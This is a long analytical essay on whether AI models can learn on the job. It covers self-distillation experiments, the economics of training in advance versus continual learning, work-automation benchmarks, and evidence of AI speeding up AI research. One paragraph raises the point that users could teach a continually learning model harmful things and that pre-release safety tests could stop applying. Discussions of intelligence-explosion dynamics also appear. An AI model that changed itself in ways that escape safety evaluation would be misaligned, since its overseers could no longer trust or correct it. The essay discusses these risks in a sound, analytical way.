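| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Experience in the context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Self-distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |

Self-distillation kept 65% of the improvement on the software tasks and 93% in the games, while training on the raw record barely helped. Self-distillation also beat conventional reinforcement learning, which passed only 17.7% of the software tasks despite making 9.6 times as many attempts.

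These results are for tasks the agent had already attempted, and for the software tasks the record included a successful attempt. On 494 new software tasks, the pass rate rose only from 4.6% to 8.8%. We would expect an employee who has fixed one kind of billing error to do much better on the next. The method also replaces real attempts with a lot of computation. In the largest run, the teacher wrote about 230,000 tokens for each software task, nearly three times the length of the original record.

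The two studies disagree about who should produce the attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the student had to produce them. When Gou and colleagues tried this on two games, the student kept only 9.1% and 0.4% of the improvement, compared with more than 96% when the teacher produced the moves. They suspect that a student without the record rarely reaches the situations where the record's lessons apply. This problem may matter less for a short chemistry answer than for a long game. Filing an expense report is more like the game, because an agent that gets stuck on the login page will never practise entering hotel tax.

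In the test most like learning on the job, Gou and colleagues repeated the whole process five times. In each round, the agent made four attempts at each of six games, trained on that experience and then lost access to the record of it. Its average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after only 20 attempts per game. But the games stayed the same, so the experiment did not test whether learning new games would make the agent worse at the old ones.

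Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, did test a changing sequence and got much worse results. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order, and compared self-distillation with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Their teacher learned from feedback on the model's attempts, whereas Shenfeld's had expert examples. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) identifies this as the main difference between the two versions of self-distillation.

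Self-distillation was ahead at first, scoring 56% in mathematics against GRPO's 45%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34%, barely above the original model's 33%, and its tool-use score was 10%, down from 49% before training. When the teacher kept changing along with the student, scores fell to almost zero in the third stage. GRPO learned more slowly, but finished above the original model in every category.

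The likely cause is the same detailed feedback that makes the method fast. If the teacher has odd habits or makes small mistakes, the student copies them at every token, and an updated teacher then repeats them. Wang and colleagues found that keeping the teacher frozen between occasional updates worked better when training on mathematics alone. So self-distillation can make a session's learning last, but one study covered only three skills and another only four, whereas an employee learns hundreds of small things in a year. In the four-skill study, the model also lost most of what it had gained.

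### Learning from millions of users

The best-known deployed example of continual weight updates is much narrower. Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor, suggests the programmer's next edit. Patel reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and keeps learning from whether users accept its suggestions.

This is an unusually good task for online learning. Every user wants the same thing from the model, each attempt takes seconds, and pressing a key to accept a suggestion also grades it. A finance department that files 1,000 expense reports a day would need almost 1,100 years to produce as many examples as Cursor gets in one day. Its examples would also be less useful for training, because a rejection may arrive weeks later and the reason may apply to only one client.

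The figure shows how much data Cursor has, which may be far more than its model needs. But Patel also notes that no company has yet shipped online learning that teaches a model different things for different users. He thinks a person can learn from a single session, but that one session contains too little information to train a better model. Dong and colleagues' results partly support him. Each round of self-distillation in their experiment used 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games, for puzzles as simple as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole.

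Sample efficiency and continual learning are therefore closely connected. If a model could learn a firm's rules from ten examples, the firm could supply those examples in a week. If it needs thousands, the developer has to pool data from many firms, and the model will learn what the firms have in common instead of what makes each one different.

### Practising in a simulation

A model could learn more from a little real experience by practising in a simulation of the job. Patel calls this dreaming. Programming agents now summarise long sessions. He imagines a command that would instead use more computing power to build a simulation of the user's work from what the agent had seen, train the model in it and save the new weights.

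EfficientZero V2 beat human scores in many Atari games after two hours of real play, which shows that the idea can work in a small world. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 extended the idea to Minecraft, a far larger game in which players explore, gather materials and build tools. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded play how the game responds to each action, then practised inside its own prediction of the game. It sometimes found diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a row, although it had never practised in the real game.

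An office is harder to simulate than Minecraft. The Minecraft recordings amount to more than a year of full-time work, and the game's rules are the same in all of them. An accounts department has no comparable recordings, and its most important rules depend on what people will do. If the hotel-tax rule is missing from the agent's experience, it will be missing from the simulation too, and the agent could practise the wrong entry thousands of times, reinforcing the mistake.

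Small errors also add up over long imagined games. In one of their text-adventure games, Gou and colleagues had a language model simulate the game while the teacher played up to 100 moves. Training on these imagined games kept only 19% of what the agent had gained from experience. Imagining two moves at a time kept 68%, and choosing single moves at points from the real record kept 87%. Across five games, staying with the real record worked better on average, although the short imagined sequences did much better in one of them.

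Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to simulated practice in principle. He and his former student Khurram Javed call made-up training data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation needs constant correction. This is a good reason not to practise for months in a fixed copy of an office, but a weaker objection to practising overnight in a copy that the next day's work will correct.

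Researchers at New York University, including LeCun, are working on such corrections for robots. Their system adjusts its predictions while planning, for example when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected, according to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026).

### Models designed to keep learning

The NYU system uses test-time training, which changes some of a model's weights while the model is in use. Google's Titans design does this for text. A small memory module beside the main model updates its own weights when the text is surprising, while the main model's weights don't change. This takes much less memory than a huge context because the module has a fixed size and has to compress what it stores.

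Nested Learning, the approach behind Behrouz and Mirrokni's comparison with amnesia, goes further by having different parts of a network learn at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the current conversation, slower ones pick up lasting patterns, and the deepest barely change. Google's test model, Hope, predicted text better than a standard model of the kind used today, and did well at finding facts hidden in long documents.

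But Hope has only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and according to Transformer, the tests did not measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the approach probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". He thought a system that learned like a person would have to collect its own training data and work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve.

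In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a design to address that problem. One part would learn by observation and another by acting. A third would decide what deserves attention, when to explore and which way of learning to use, as a child does when she stops watching and tries for herself. At present, engineers make most of these decisions for AI systems. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* explains that the researchers would develop the third part by a kind of artificial evolution, over millions of simulated lifetimes. This would need fast simulators with realistic physics and social behaviour, which do not exist yet. The proposal describes what a continual learner might contain, but there is no working system to test.

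Sutton and Javed want to remove the separation between training and use altogether. Their company, Oak Lab, aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns constantly and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a brain uses. It has not yet demonstrated either the size or the power target. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so that they can learn something new. But besides staying able to learn, a network has to preserve what it learned before.

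A model can also change its weights without ordinary training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model examined its weights and graded answers to maths problems, then edited some weights directly. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

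### What companies had released by December 2026

Customers could buy long contexts, automatic summaries, stored memories and tools for fine-tuning a model on their own data. Cursor's model learned from its users as a group, and the start-up Trajectory retrained openly available models on individual clients' feedback. None of these gave a customer what Patel asks for, which is a leading model that learns one firm's ways from ordinary work and keeps them in its weights.

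On 2 December, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) still described the reasoning models that businesses use as needing repeated guidance, like new employees. Devotion adds a separate model that learns how a firm works and uses this to improve each request before it reaches the main model. The start-up has an interest in saying that existing models don't learn, but the larger companies' products are consistent with its description. Devotion's product also doesn't change the main model's weights, so it is closer to a very good set of notes than to an employee who has changed with experience.

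Technical difficulty may not be the only reason for the delay. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, says that customers trust a model partly because its weights stay the same, so what worked yesterday should work today. If every customer's copy kept learning, two firms could get different answers to the same question. A dishonest user could also teach the model something harmful. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in January 2026 that the safety tests a company ran before release might no longer apply to the model its customers were using.

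## Deciding when training in advance is worth its cost

Human-like learners would make much specialised training a waste of money, but not all of it. Even an agent that learned an unfamiliar program as quickly as a new employee, and still knew it a month later, would use computing power and a colleague's time while it learned, and would make some mistakes. If a million customers each had an agent learn the same program, all of this would happen a million times, whereas a developer could pay to train the model once beforehand.

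### The break-even point

Training in advance saves money when

one-time cost of training < number of deployments × cost of learning on the job

A deployment here means one agent starting work for one user. Take the spreadsheet order priced earlier, in which a $300,000 copy of the program and 500 tasks at $3,400 each, including the computing for practice, came to $2 million. If an agent can learn the program on the job for $20, the break-even point is

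$2,000,000 ÷ $20 = 100,000 deployments

A popular spreadsheet program has far more users than that. But for an expense program that one firm wrote for its 50 employees, training a model would cost $40,000 per user to save $20.

The prices in the order follow published estimates, but the number of tasks is an assumption, and the $20 is a guess not based on any measurement. That amount would buy about 1.3 million tokens at the $15 per million that Erdil and colleagues used, or 24 minutes of work from a colleague who costs the firm $50 an hour. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, which would greatly change the break-even point.

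| Cost of learning on the job | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| $2 | 1,000,000 deployments |
| $20 | 100,000 deployments |
| $200 | 10,000 deployments |
| $2,000 | 1,000 deployments |

The program with 50 users misses the break-even point in every row. Even a $20,000 copy with 50 tasks would cost $3,800 per user.

The rule also assumes that the agent keeps what it learns. Most present models don't, so unless notes carry the lesson over, the firm pays for it again in every session. Training in advance would then pay for itself with far fewer users than if the agent kept the lesson. If each user runs 250 sessions a year, 400 users would reach the break-even point of 100,000 sessions in one year, but the program with 50 users would need eight. Developers therefore have a good reason to train these models for moderately common tools, but seldom for tools that only one firm uses.

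Computing and a colleague's time may not be the largest costs. A fuller version of the rule replaces the cost of learning with everything the firm gains from a trained agent:

gain per deployment = cost of learning avoided + cost of mistakes avoided + value of better or faster work afterwards

Suppose an agent that is still learning has a 2% chance of paying the wrong supplier, at an average loss of $5,000. Training that removed this risk would be worth $100 per deployment. If the trained agent's work is also worth $80 more, the total gain is $200 and the break-even point falls to 10,000 deployments. These figures are invented, but a small risk of an expensive mistake can outweigh the cost of learning, as it does for pilots.

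Some learning will remain whatever the developer does. A model that has practised on a perfect copy of the expense program still has to learn that a particular accounts department wants hotel tax on its own line. If training saves only three quarters of the $20, the break-even point rises to about 133,000.

The developer can also train later models in the same environment. Kourabi and Patel describe environments as one-time purchases that companies reuse. Five training runs accounted for $1.2 million of the order, so another run for the next model would cost $240,000, which the developer would recover after 12,000 deployments. Reuse only works if the program hasn't changed much and the tasks are still hard enough to teach the new model something.

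Falling AI prices reduce the cost of both training in advance and learning on the job. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of the environment would fall from $2 million to about $892,000 in a year. If the whole $20 for learning on the job were spent on computing, that cost would fall to about $1.54, and the break-even point would rise to about 580,000 deployments. But if half of the $20 paid for a colleague's time, learning on the job would still cost $10.77, and the break-even point would fall to about 83,000. Cheaper computing therefore favours learning on the job only if the agent can learn without taking up much of people's time.

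### Copying what one agent has learned

So far, each agent has had to learn the program separately. But copies of an agent could share what they learn, which Patel considers one of the great advantages of AGI. One agent could learn a spreadsheet program, and its developer could copy what it learned to every customer's agent.

This would change the calculation more than any of the adjustments above. Basic competence might then cost $20 in total. Expert skill would cost more, but if a specialist spent 500 hours teaching one agent at $100 an hour, the total would be $50,000, a fortieth of the price of the environment. Companies would have little reason to buy thousands of graded tasks for ordinary office tools, except to let agents practise for rare or dangerous situations.

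So Patel would be right that much of the present training method was pointless, and human-like learning would make specialised training cheaper. But developers would still do some of that training before release, because customers don't want to wait while an agent learns to use a spreadsheet that another copy has already mastered.

Millidge suggested to Patel that agents might go out to different jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model. Current methods would struggle to combine these lessons, because training a model on one set can damage what it learned from another. A firm may also refuse to let its supplier share what an agent learned there, especially with a competitor. Patel expects diminishing returns, because agents doing the same job would keep meeting the same problems. The first thousand agents working as consultants might each learn a lot, and the next thousand less.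 The shared model would then know most of what consultants need everywhere, but each agent would still have to learn about its own client.

### The macrophage and the web browser

The AI researcher at Patel's dinner proposed training a model to spot macrophages on the biologist's slides. Whether that makes sense depends mostly on how many laboratories could use the same model.

Suppose it costs $10,000 to label enough cells and train an image classifier, while an agent that learns like a person needs an hour of corrections from a biologist who costs $100 an hour. For one laboratory, the classifier costs 100 times as much. If she has 40 small tasks like this, the bill is $400,000 instead of $4,000, and the laboratory may have to pay part of it again when it changes a stain. But if 1,000 laboratories prepared their slides in the same way, the classifier would cost each of them only $10, and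 the AI researcher's plan would be better. (All of these prices are invented.)

The task also has a part common to all laboratories and a part local to this one. Macrophages have features that any biologist would recognise, and a developer could train a model on those once. The model would then need corrections only to learn the effect of this laboratory's stain and preparation. The biologist learned in a similar way, because she already knew a lot about cells when she first saw these slides. Her few words of correction take little effort because her education has already covered the common part.

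Browsers and terminals are at the other extreme. Patel accepted in December 2025 that it makes sense to train models in advance to use them fluently. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he went further, imagining a person who could become a competent programmer only by reading every public project on GitHub. Nobody would pay to train her, because she would spend much of her life studying and could then work on only one project at a time. An AI company can pay for equally inefficient training because it can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Across a billion sessions, a $2 million environment costs a fifth of a cent per session.

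This reasoning largely undermines the claim that human-like learning would make specialised training pointless, at least for common work. Patel's stronger objection is about work that nobody can prepare for because it is too rare or depends on one firm's habits.

Current models can sometimes learn a rare tool without such preparation. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in November 2026, describes asking Anthropic's new model to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. The writer could find no public instructions. The model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to light the keys and read the knob, and wrote six games from a single prompt. No company would have paid for an RL environment to teach this. But this is one user's account, and the model had code to read, which it already does very well, whereas the biologist's judgement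 about a doubtful cell may not be written down anywhere.

### What the companies' spending reveals

Patel infers from the companies' spending that they don't expect their models to learn well. That follows only if a company that did expect this would spend differently. For common tools, it might spend the same way, because training in advance can be worth the money even if the model could learn the tool by itself.

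A company also needs income before a better learner arrives. Suppose the $2 million environment brings in $1.5 million of extra profit a year until a human-like learner makes it worthless. If that happens after two years, the company gains $1 million. If it happens after one year, the company loses $500,000. With p as the probability that the learner arrives after one year rather than two, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

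(1 − p) × 1 − p × 0.5 = 1 − 1.5p

This is positive if p is below two thirds, so the company should buy the environment unless it is more than two-thirds sure that human-like learning is only a year away. The case for buying is stronger if human-like learning might take longer than two years.

The purchases fit this explanation fairly well. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies concentrate on valuable tasks with measurable results, and expected demand for office tasks to "explode". Anthropic's revenue also gives it reason to care about the next year or two. Amodei told Patel that revenue had grown from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Patel's own example, skill at making consultants' slides, is easy to explain as something customers will soon pay for.

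Hedging can make a company's spending a poor guide to its expectations. Amodei thought there was about a 50% chance that AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center" were one to three years away. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic was not buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei replied that the company had to order it a year or two ahead, and could go bankrupt if it bought a trillion dollars' worth and revenue grew a year later than expected. Judging by those orders alone, someone would think he expected slower progress than he did. A company can have similar reasons to keep buying RL environments while it works on continual learning. Amodei said Anthropic was doing this, and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

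The head of an AI company has reasons to sound optimistic, so Patel looks at what companies do. But the purchases are ambiguous, because if environments are meant to teach models to generalise, as Amodei claims, a company would still buy many different ones with skills in common. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on shared skills. A supplier also reported that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities, and an interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. This suggests that buyers care about transfer.

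Other purchases look more like attempts to cover particular jobs. Patel found data companies advertising for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings and prepare templates for market research. Simple websites would also provide variety for much less money than a faithful copy of a complex product. The buyers are probably paying for both variety and coverage of particular jobs, but outsiders don't know how much they spend on each.

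The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments is also only about 2.5% of its recent rate of spending on computing and infrastructure, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at close to $40 billion a year for the third quarter of 2026. This comparison overstates spending on general methods, since some of the computing is used for practice in the environments and some for serving customers. Even so, the small share makes it hard to argue that the companies rely entirely on teaching skills one by one.

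The spending shows that the companies are not confident of having human-like learners within a few months, but it is much weaker evidence about two or three years from now. Millidge called it a modest reason to expect AGI later, which seems about right. Direct tests are better evidence of how well present models learn, and they give mixed results. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on repeated attempts at a complex board game, and reported that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience. Two months later, Astra learned ARC Prize's much simpler games in fewer moves than most people.

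### How much automation is possible without it

The other half of Patel's argument is that AGI cannot be near if models don't learn on the job. This is fairly strong because he requires AGI to do whole jobs, and a single important task that depends on local knowledge is enough to stop a model from doing the whole job. Automation could still be widespread with models that fall well short of that requirement.

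An accounts department might have ten employees who each do 20 tasks a day. An agent can do 16 of each person's tasks, but the other four require knowledge of the firm that it cannot pick up. That leaves 40 tasks a day, which is enough work for two people. If someone must also check all 160 of the agent's tasks, and checking a task takes a quarter as long as doing it, the checking adds enough work for two more people. The firm then needs four people instead of ten, even though the agent cannot do any one employee's whole job.

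Real work may not divide cleanly into tasks that need local knowledge and tasks that don't. If local knowledge affects a small decision in every task, the agent may not finish any of them without help. Patel points out that in knowledge work, one weak step can ruin the value of all the others. The outcome therefore depends on what share of the work needs local knowledge and whether a firm can separate that part from the rest.

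No published test measures that share directly, but some tests differ in how much a worker would need to know about a particular organisation. GDPval draws tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of writing a report for a police chief on buying new rifles. Models do well on such tasks when everything needed fits in the prompt, and less well when a worker would have built up that knowledge over time.

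The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, about twice as many as the company's earlier Opus 4.8. This sixfold rise happened without any company releasing a human-like learner. But freelance projects are ones that clients could hand to an outsider with a brief, so they probably require less local knowledge than an employee's ordinary work.

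Fable 5 did much worse on AA-Briefcase, which imitates projects lasting several weeks and scatters the information across thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 led the ranking but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the requirements. The drop from 15.8% to 3% fits Patel's view that local context is the obstacle, but the tests also differ in subject and length, and meeting every requirement is a very strict standard.

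A tester could tell these causes apart by giving one copy of the agent the scattered files and another a single page with all the relevant facts. If the second copy did far better, the agent's main problem would be finding and using local information. If both failed, the task would be too hard for the agent, and months of experience in the firm might not help.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) comes closer to professional work. Its designers surveyed 227 experts about their daily work before writing 480 tasks, split equally between investment banking, management consulting and law. In January 2026, the best scores in the three jobs were between 22.7% and 27.3%, from models that are now old. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this test together with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but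 consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores from any model, old or new, to mean that AI can do whole jobs.

Epoch AI has also tested AI models on its own staff's work. In a November 2026 report, none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee. This suggests that a model with high benchmark scores can't necessarily replace a worker yet. But the test covered only one research organisation's work, and a model that falls short of an employee's standard may still save the employee time.

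Amodei argues that an agent could learn much local knowledge quickly. Patel asked him about video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. Amodei answered that a capable agent could look at earlier interviews, read the audience's comments, study the history of edits and question the staff. It might then learn in one session much of what takes an editor six months. Patel replied that he still hires people even for simple text tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He said models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he has no lasting way to help them improve as he would with an employee.

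Patel and Amodei may both be right about different parts of an editor's job. Past edits show which jokes Patel kept, and an agent can study hundreds of them in minutes. They don't show why he rejected a clip, or whether he has changed his mind since last month. Amodei expects trillions of dollars of revenue even if continual learning never arrives. He sells the product, but his forecast could come true without a model completely replacing any editor.

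Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and teacher, accepts much of Patel's description but doesn't draw the same contrast between useful and human-like models. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he writes that developers improve models through piecemeal, laborious work on data and practice environments, and that people generalise far more widely from much less. He doubts that language models will lead to AGI within a few years, but he expects the piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress even without a breakthrough.

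An employer could learn more from its own records than from any of these benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes periodically testing AI on tasks that people regularly do. The accounts department could keep a list of such tasks for a month and note whether a competent accountant from another firm could have done each one from the files alone. Tasks that an outsider could do are candidates for training in advance. For the rest, the department would need an agent that can learn from the people who work there.

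## Whether models that learn slowly could automate the research that would fix this

People who expect AGI within about five years reply to Patel that RLVR could make a model good at AI research even if the model learns slowly, because AI researchers work mostly on computers and a program can often check whether an experiment succeeded. A company could then run a million copies of an automated researcher as good as Ilya Sutskever to work out how models could learn from experience as people do. On this view, specialised training would only have to succeed in AI research, because the automated researchers would develop models that could learn other occupations.

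Patel likens this to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and plans to make it up in volume, because every copy of the automated researcher would lack a child's ability to learn. He also points out that an automated researcher doesn't need a consultant's slide-making skills, so a company that believed in this plan would have no reason to teach its models those skills.

The point about slides is fairly weak, because a company that expects to automate research in a few years still needs income until then.

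The point about children is better, but it needs narrowing. Evolution produced the human way of learning by trial and error, so a process without a good learning method can still produce one. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years. A researcher with less time has to learn from each failure, and when a method is untried, she has no textbook and only a few confusing results. A model that needs thousands of examples would do worst at this kind of work. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much AI research is like this.

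### Which research tasks a model can practise

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, collects public evidence on this in *Automating AI Research*. The table shows four of the tasks he describes.

| Task | How a program checks the result | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | Times the new code | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |
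| Reproducing a published paper's results | Compares the answers with known ones | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Building systems for machine learning contests | Uses the contest's own scoring | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Improving a small language model by further training | Runs standard tests on it | no earlier figure | 25% to 28%, against 51% for human teams (April 2026) |

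On the first task, a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. All four tasks produce a score and are easy to repeat from the same starting point, so current training methods suit them well.

Deciding what to investigate is harder to score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test using 129 real research sessions, deliberately chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is real progress, but it doesn't show that a model can match researchers' good decisions. A test that included those would be much more informative.

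The search for a better learning method involves both kinds of work. An agent can propose a change, train a small model with it on a fixed amount of data, and count how many examples that model needs to learn a new task. Kim and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment with 200 million tokens, and an agent could run many of them. But the company also has to find out whether the change still helps a very large model, and whether what the model learned lasts through months of work.

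Suppose the agents come up with 1,000 ideas that cost $100 each to test on small models. The best 20 get a $100,000 test each, and the best two get a full-sized test at $50 million each. (These prices are invented.)

1,000 × $100 + 20 × $100,000 + 2 × $50 million = $102.1 million

Nearly all the money goes on the last two tests. A thousand more ideas would cost almost nothing, but they would help only if someone could tell from small experiments which ideas were worth a large test. That takes research judgement, the skill models are weakest at.

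Anthropic ran into this difficulty in one of its experiments. It had a team of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

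Clark thinks AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas but may not need to, because most progress comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good argument for expecting AI to help build the next model of the current kind. Whether it also answers Patel depends on what human-like learning requires. Many small improvements could close the gap if Greenblatt is right that models differ from people only by degree. But if Byrnes is right that people use a method nobody has discovered, closing it would take one of the rare ideas that Clark thinks AI cannot yet produce.

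### How much research AI already does

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at AL3, where the model does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

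Anthropic calculated the share from internal records such as Slack messages, and noted that its own models made the ratings. The figure measures how much of the work Claude leads, which may differ from how much of the important work it leads. If people keep the hardest decisions for themselves, the share could rise substantially before Claude made any of those decisions.

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and said on 6 September that it had met this goal. It uses the term for a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Anthropic similarly says that Claude at least matches skilled people at carrying out a specified experiment but is much worse than they are at choosing goals.

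The best later evidence comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On those central estimates, AI adds about 0.8 years of progress, measured at the old rate, to every calendar year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included other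 developers' models.

Anthropic's staff put their own gains much higher. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but a large gain for individuals can go with a small one for the company. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of her time writing code and running experiments, and the other 20% deciding what to try. If agents make the first part ten times as fast, her total speed-up is

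1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6 times

If the work that fills four-fifths of a researcher's time took no time, she would still be only five times as fast. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, so human attention already seems to be in short supply.

METR's findings count against the strongest form of Patel's objection, because models without human-like learning are evidently speeding up AI research. But the findings don't show that this research is producing better learners. METR measured progress with an index of benchmark scores, and warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. A company could raise such scores by having agents write RL environments and clean up training data faster. Better data was also the larger source of gains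 in the experiment that Patel and his collaborators ran on small models.

Outsiders cannot find out which it was, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

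### Forethought's argument that data would only slow things down

Forethought asks whether, once AI can do this research, a shortage of data would stop a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems in a data centre improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of chips grows slowly. The starting point is when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could delay this point, especially if reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly and developers have to build practice tasks for most parts of AI research. So the essay doesn't show that Patel's opponents can complete the first step of their plan.

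It also accepts much of his point about weak learners. A model learns today's methods from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. When AI invents a new method, none of that material exists, and one AI-written paper about it won't teach a model that needs thousands of examples. Automated researchers might therefore match people at using existing methods but fall behind them at using methods the AI invented. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". A company could address it by having AI generate many examples of each new method, or by improving how models learn.

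Data quality causes a second delay. Developers now improve their data partly by paying experts to show how they work. Once models are better than the experts, AI has to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to be slower but thinks it is possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving the problem.

The essay argues that neither delay would stop progress from accelerating if each delay stays about the same size from stage to stage. An example with invented numbers shows how much this conclusion depends on that condition.

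| | First advance | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage of data | 12 months | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Every advance takes 50% longer | 18 months | 12 | 8 | 5.3 |
| The handicap grows by half each time | 18 months | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Forethought expects something like the second row and would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long. The third row seems possible too. The first new method would differ from familiar ones in only a few respects, so human writing would still help a model understand it. The tenth might build on nine others that no person ever wrote about, which would make it harder for a model that learns slowly to understand. Better learning methods would remove this difficulty, but the research is supposed to discover them, so the argument holds only if some of them arrive early.

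The essay also deliberately excludes the obstacle that some improvements to AI software help only when developers train with more computing power and data. Forethought says this could "very plausibly block" an intelligence explosion, but classes it as a shortage of computing power. It therefore concludes that a lack of data would not be what stopped one.

### Reed's argument that the data does not exist

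Tom Reed takes the opposite side in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed thinks AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre would keep getting better at tests without getting better at most of what people do.

In his view, models become good at what they can practise. Code is unusual because the text on GitHub is the work itself, while for most jobs the internet has only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Training on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. No collection comparable to GitHub exists for raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group. He argues that greater sample efficiency would not help, because even a learner that gets a thousand times as much from each example needs some examples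 to learn from.

Reed doubts that simulation could fill the gap, because automated researchers who don't understand a task can't tell whether a simulation of it is accurate enough to be useful. Even in programming, he notes, the people in charge of a project would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on a well-known test. Some of the information also doesn't exist until someone acts, such as how customers will respond to a new product.

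Reed applies the same reasoning to continual learning. Automated researchers might try to design a method that lets a model learn any job quickly once it is deployed. But to choose between two methods, they would need to test them on a varied set of real problems, like the one evolution had. He concludes that very capable general AI will still come, but through years of use in real businesses.

### The premise on which they part

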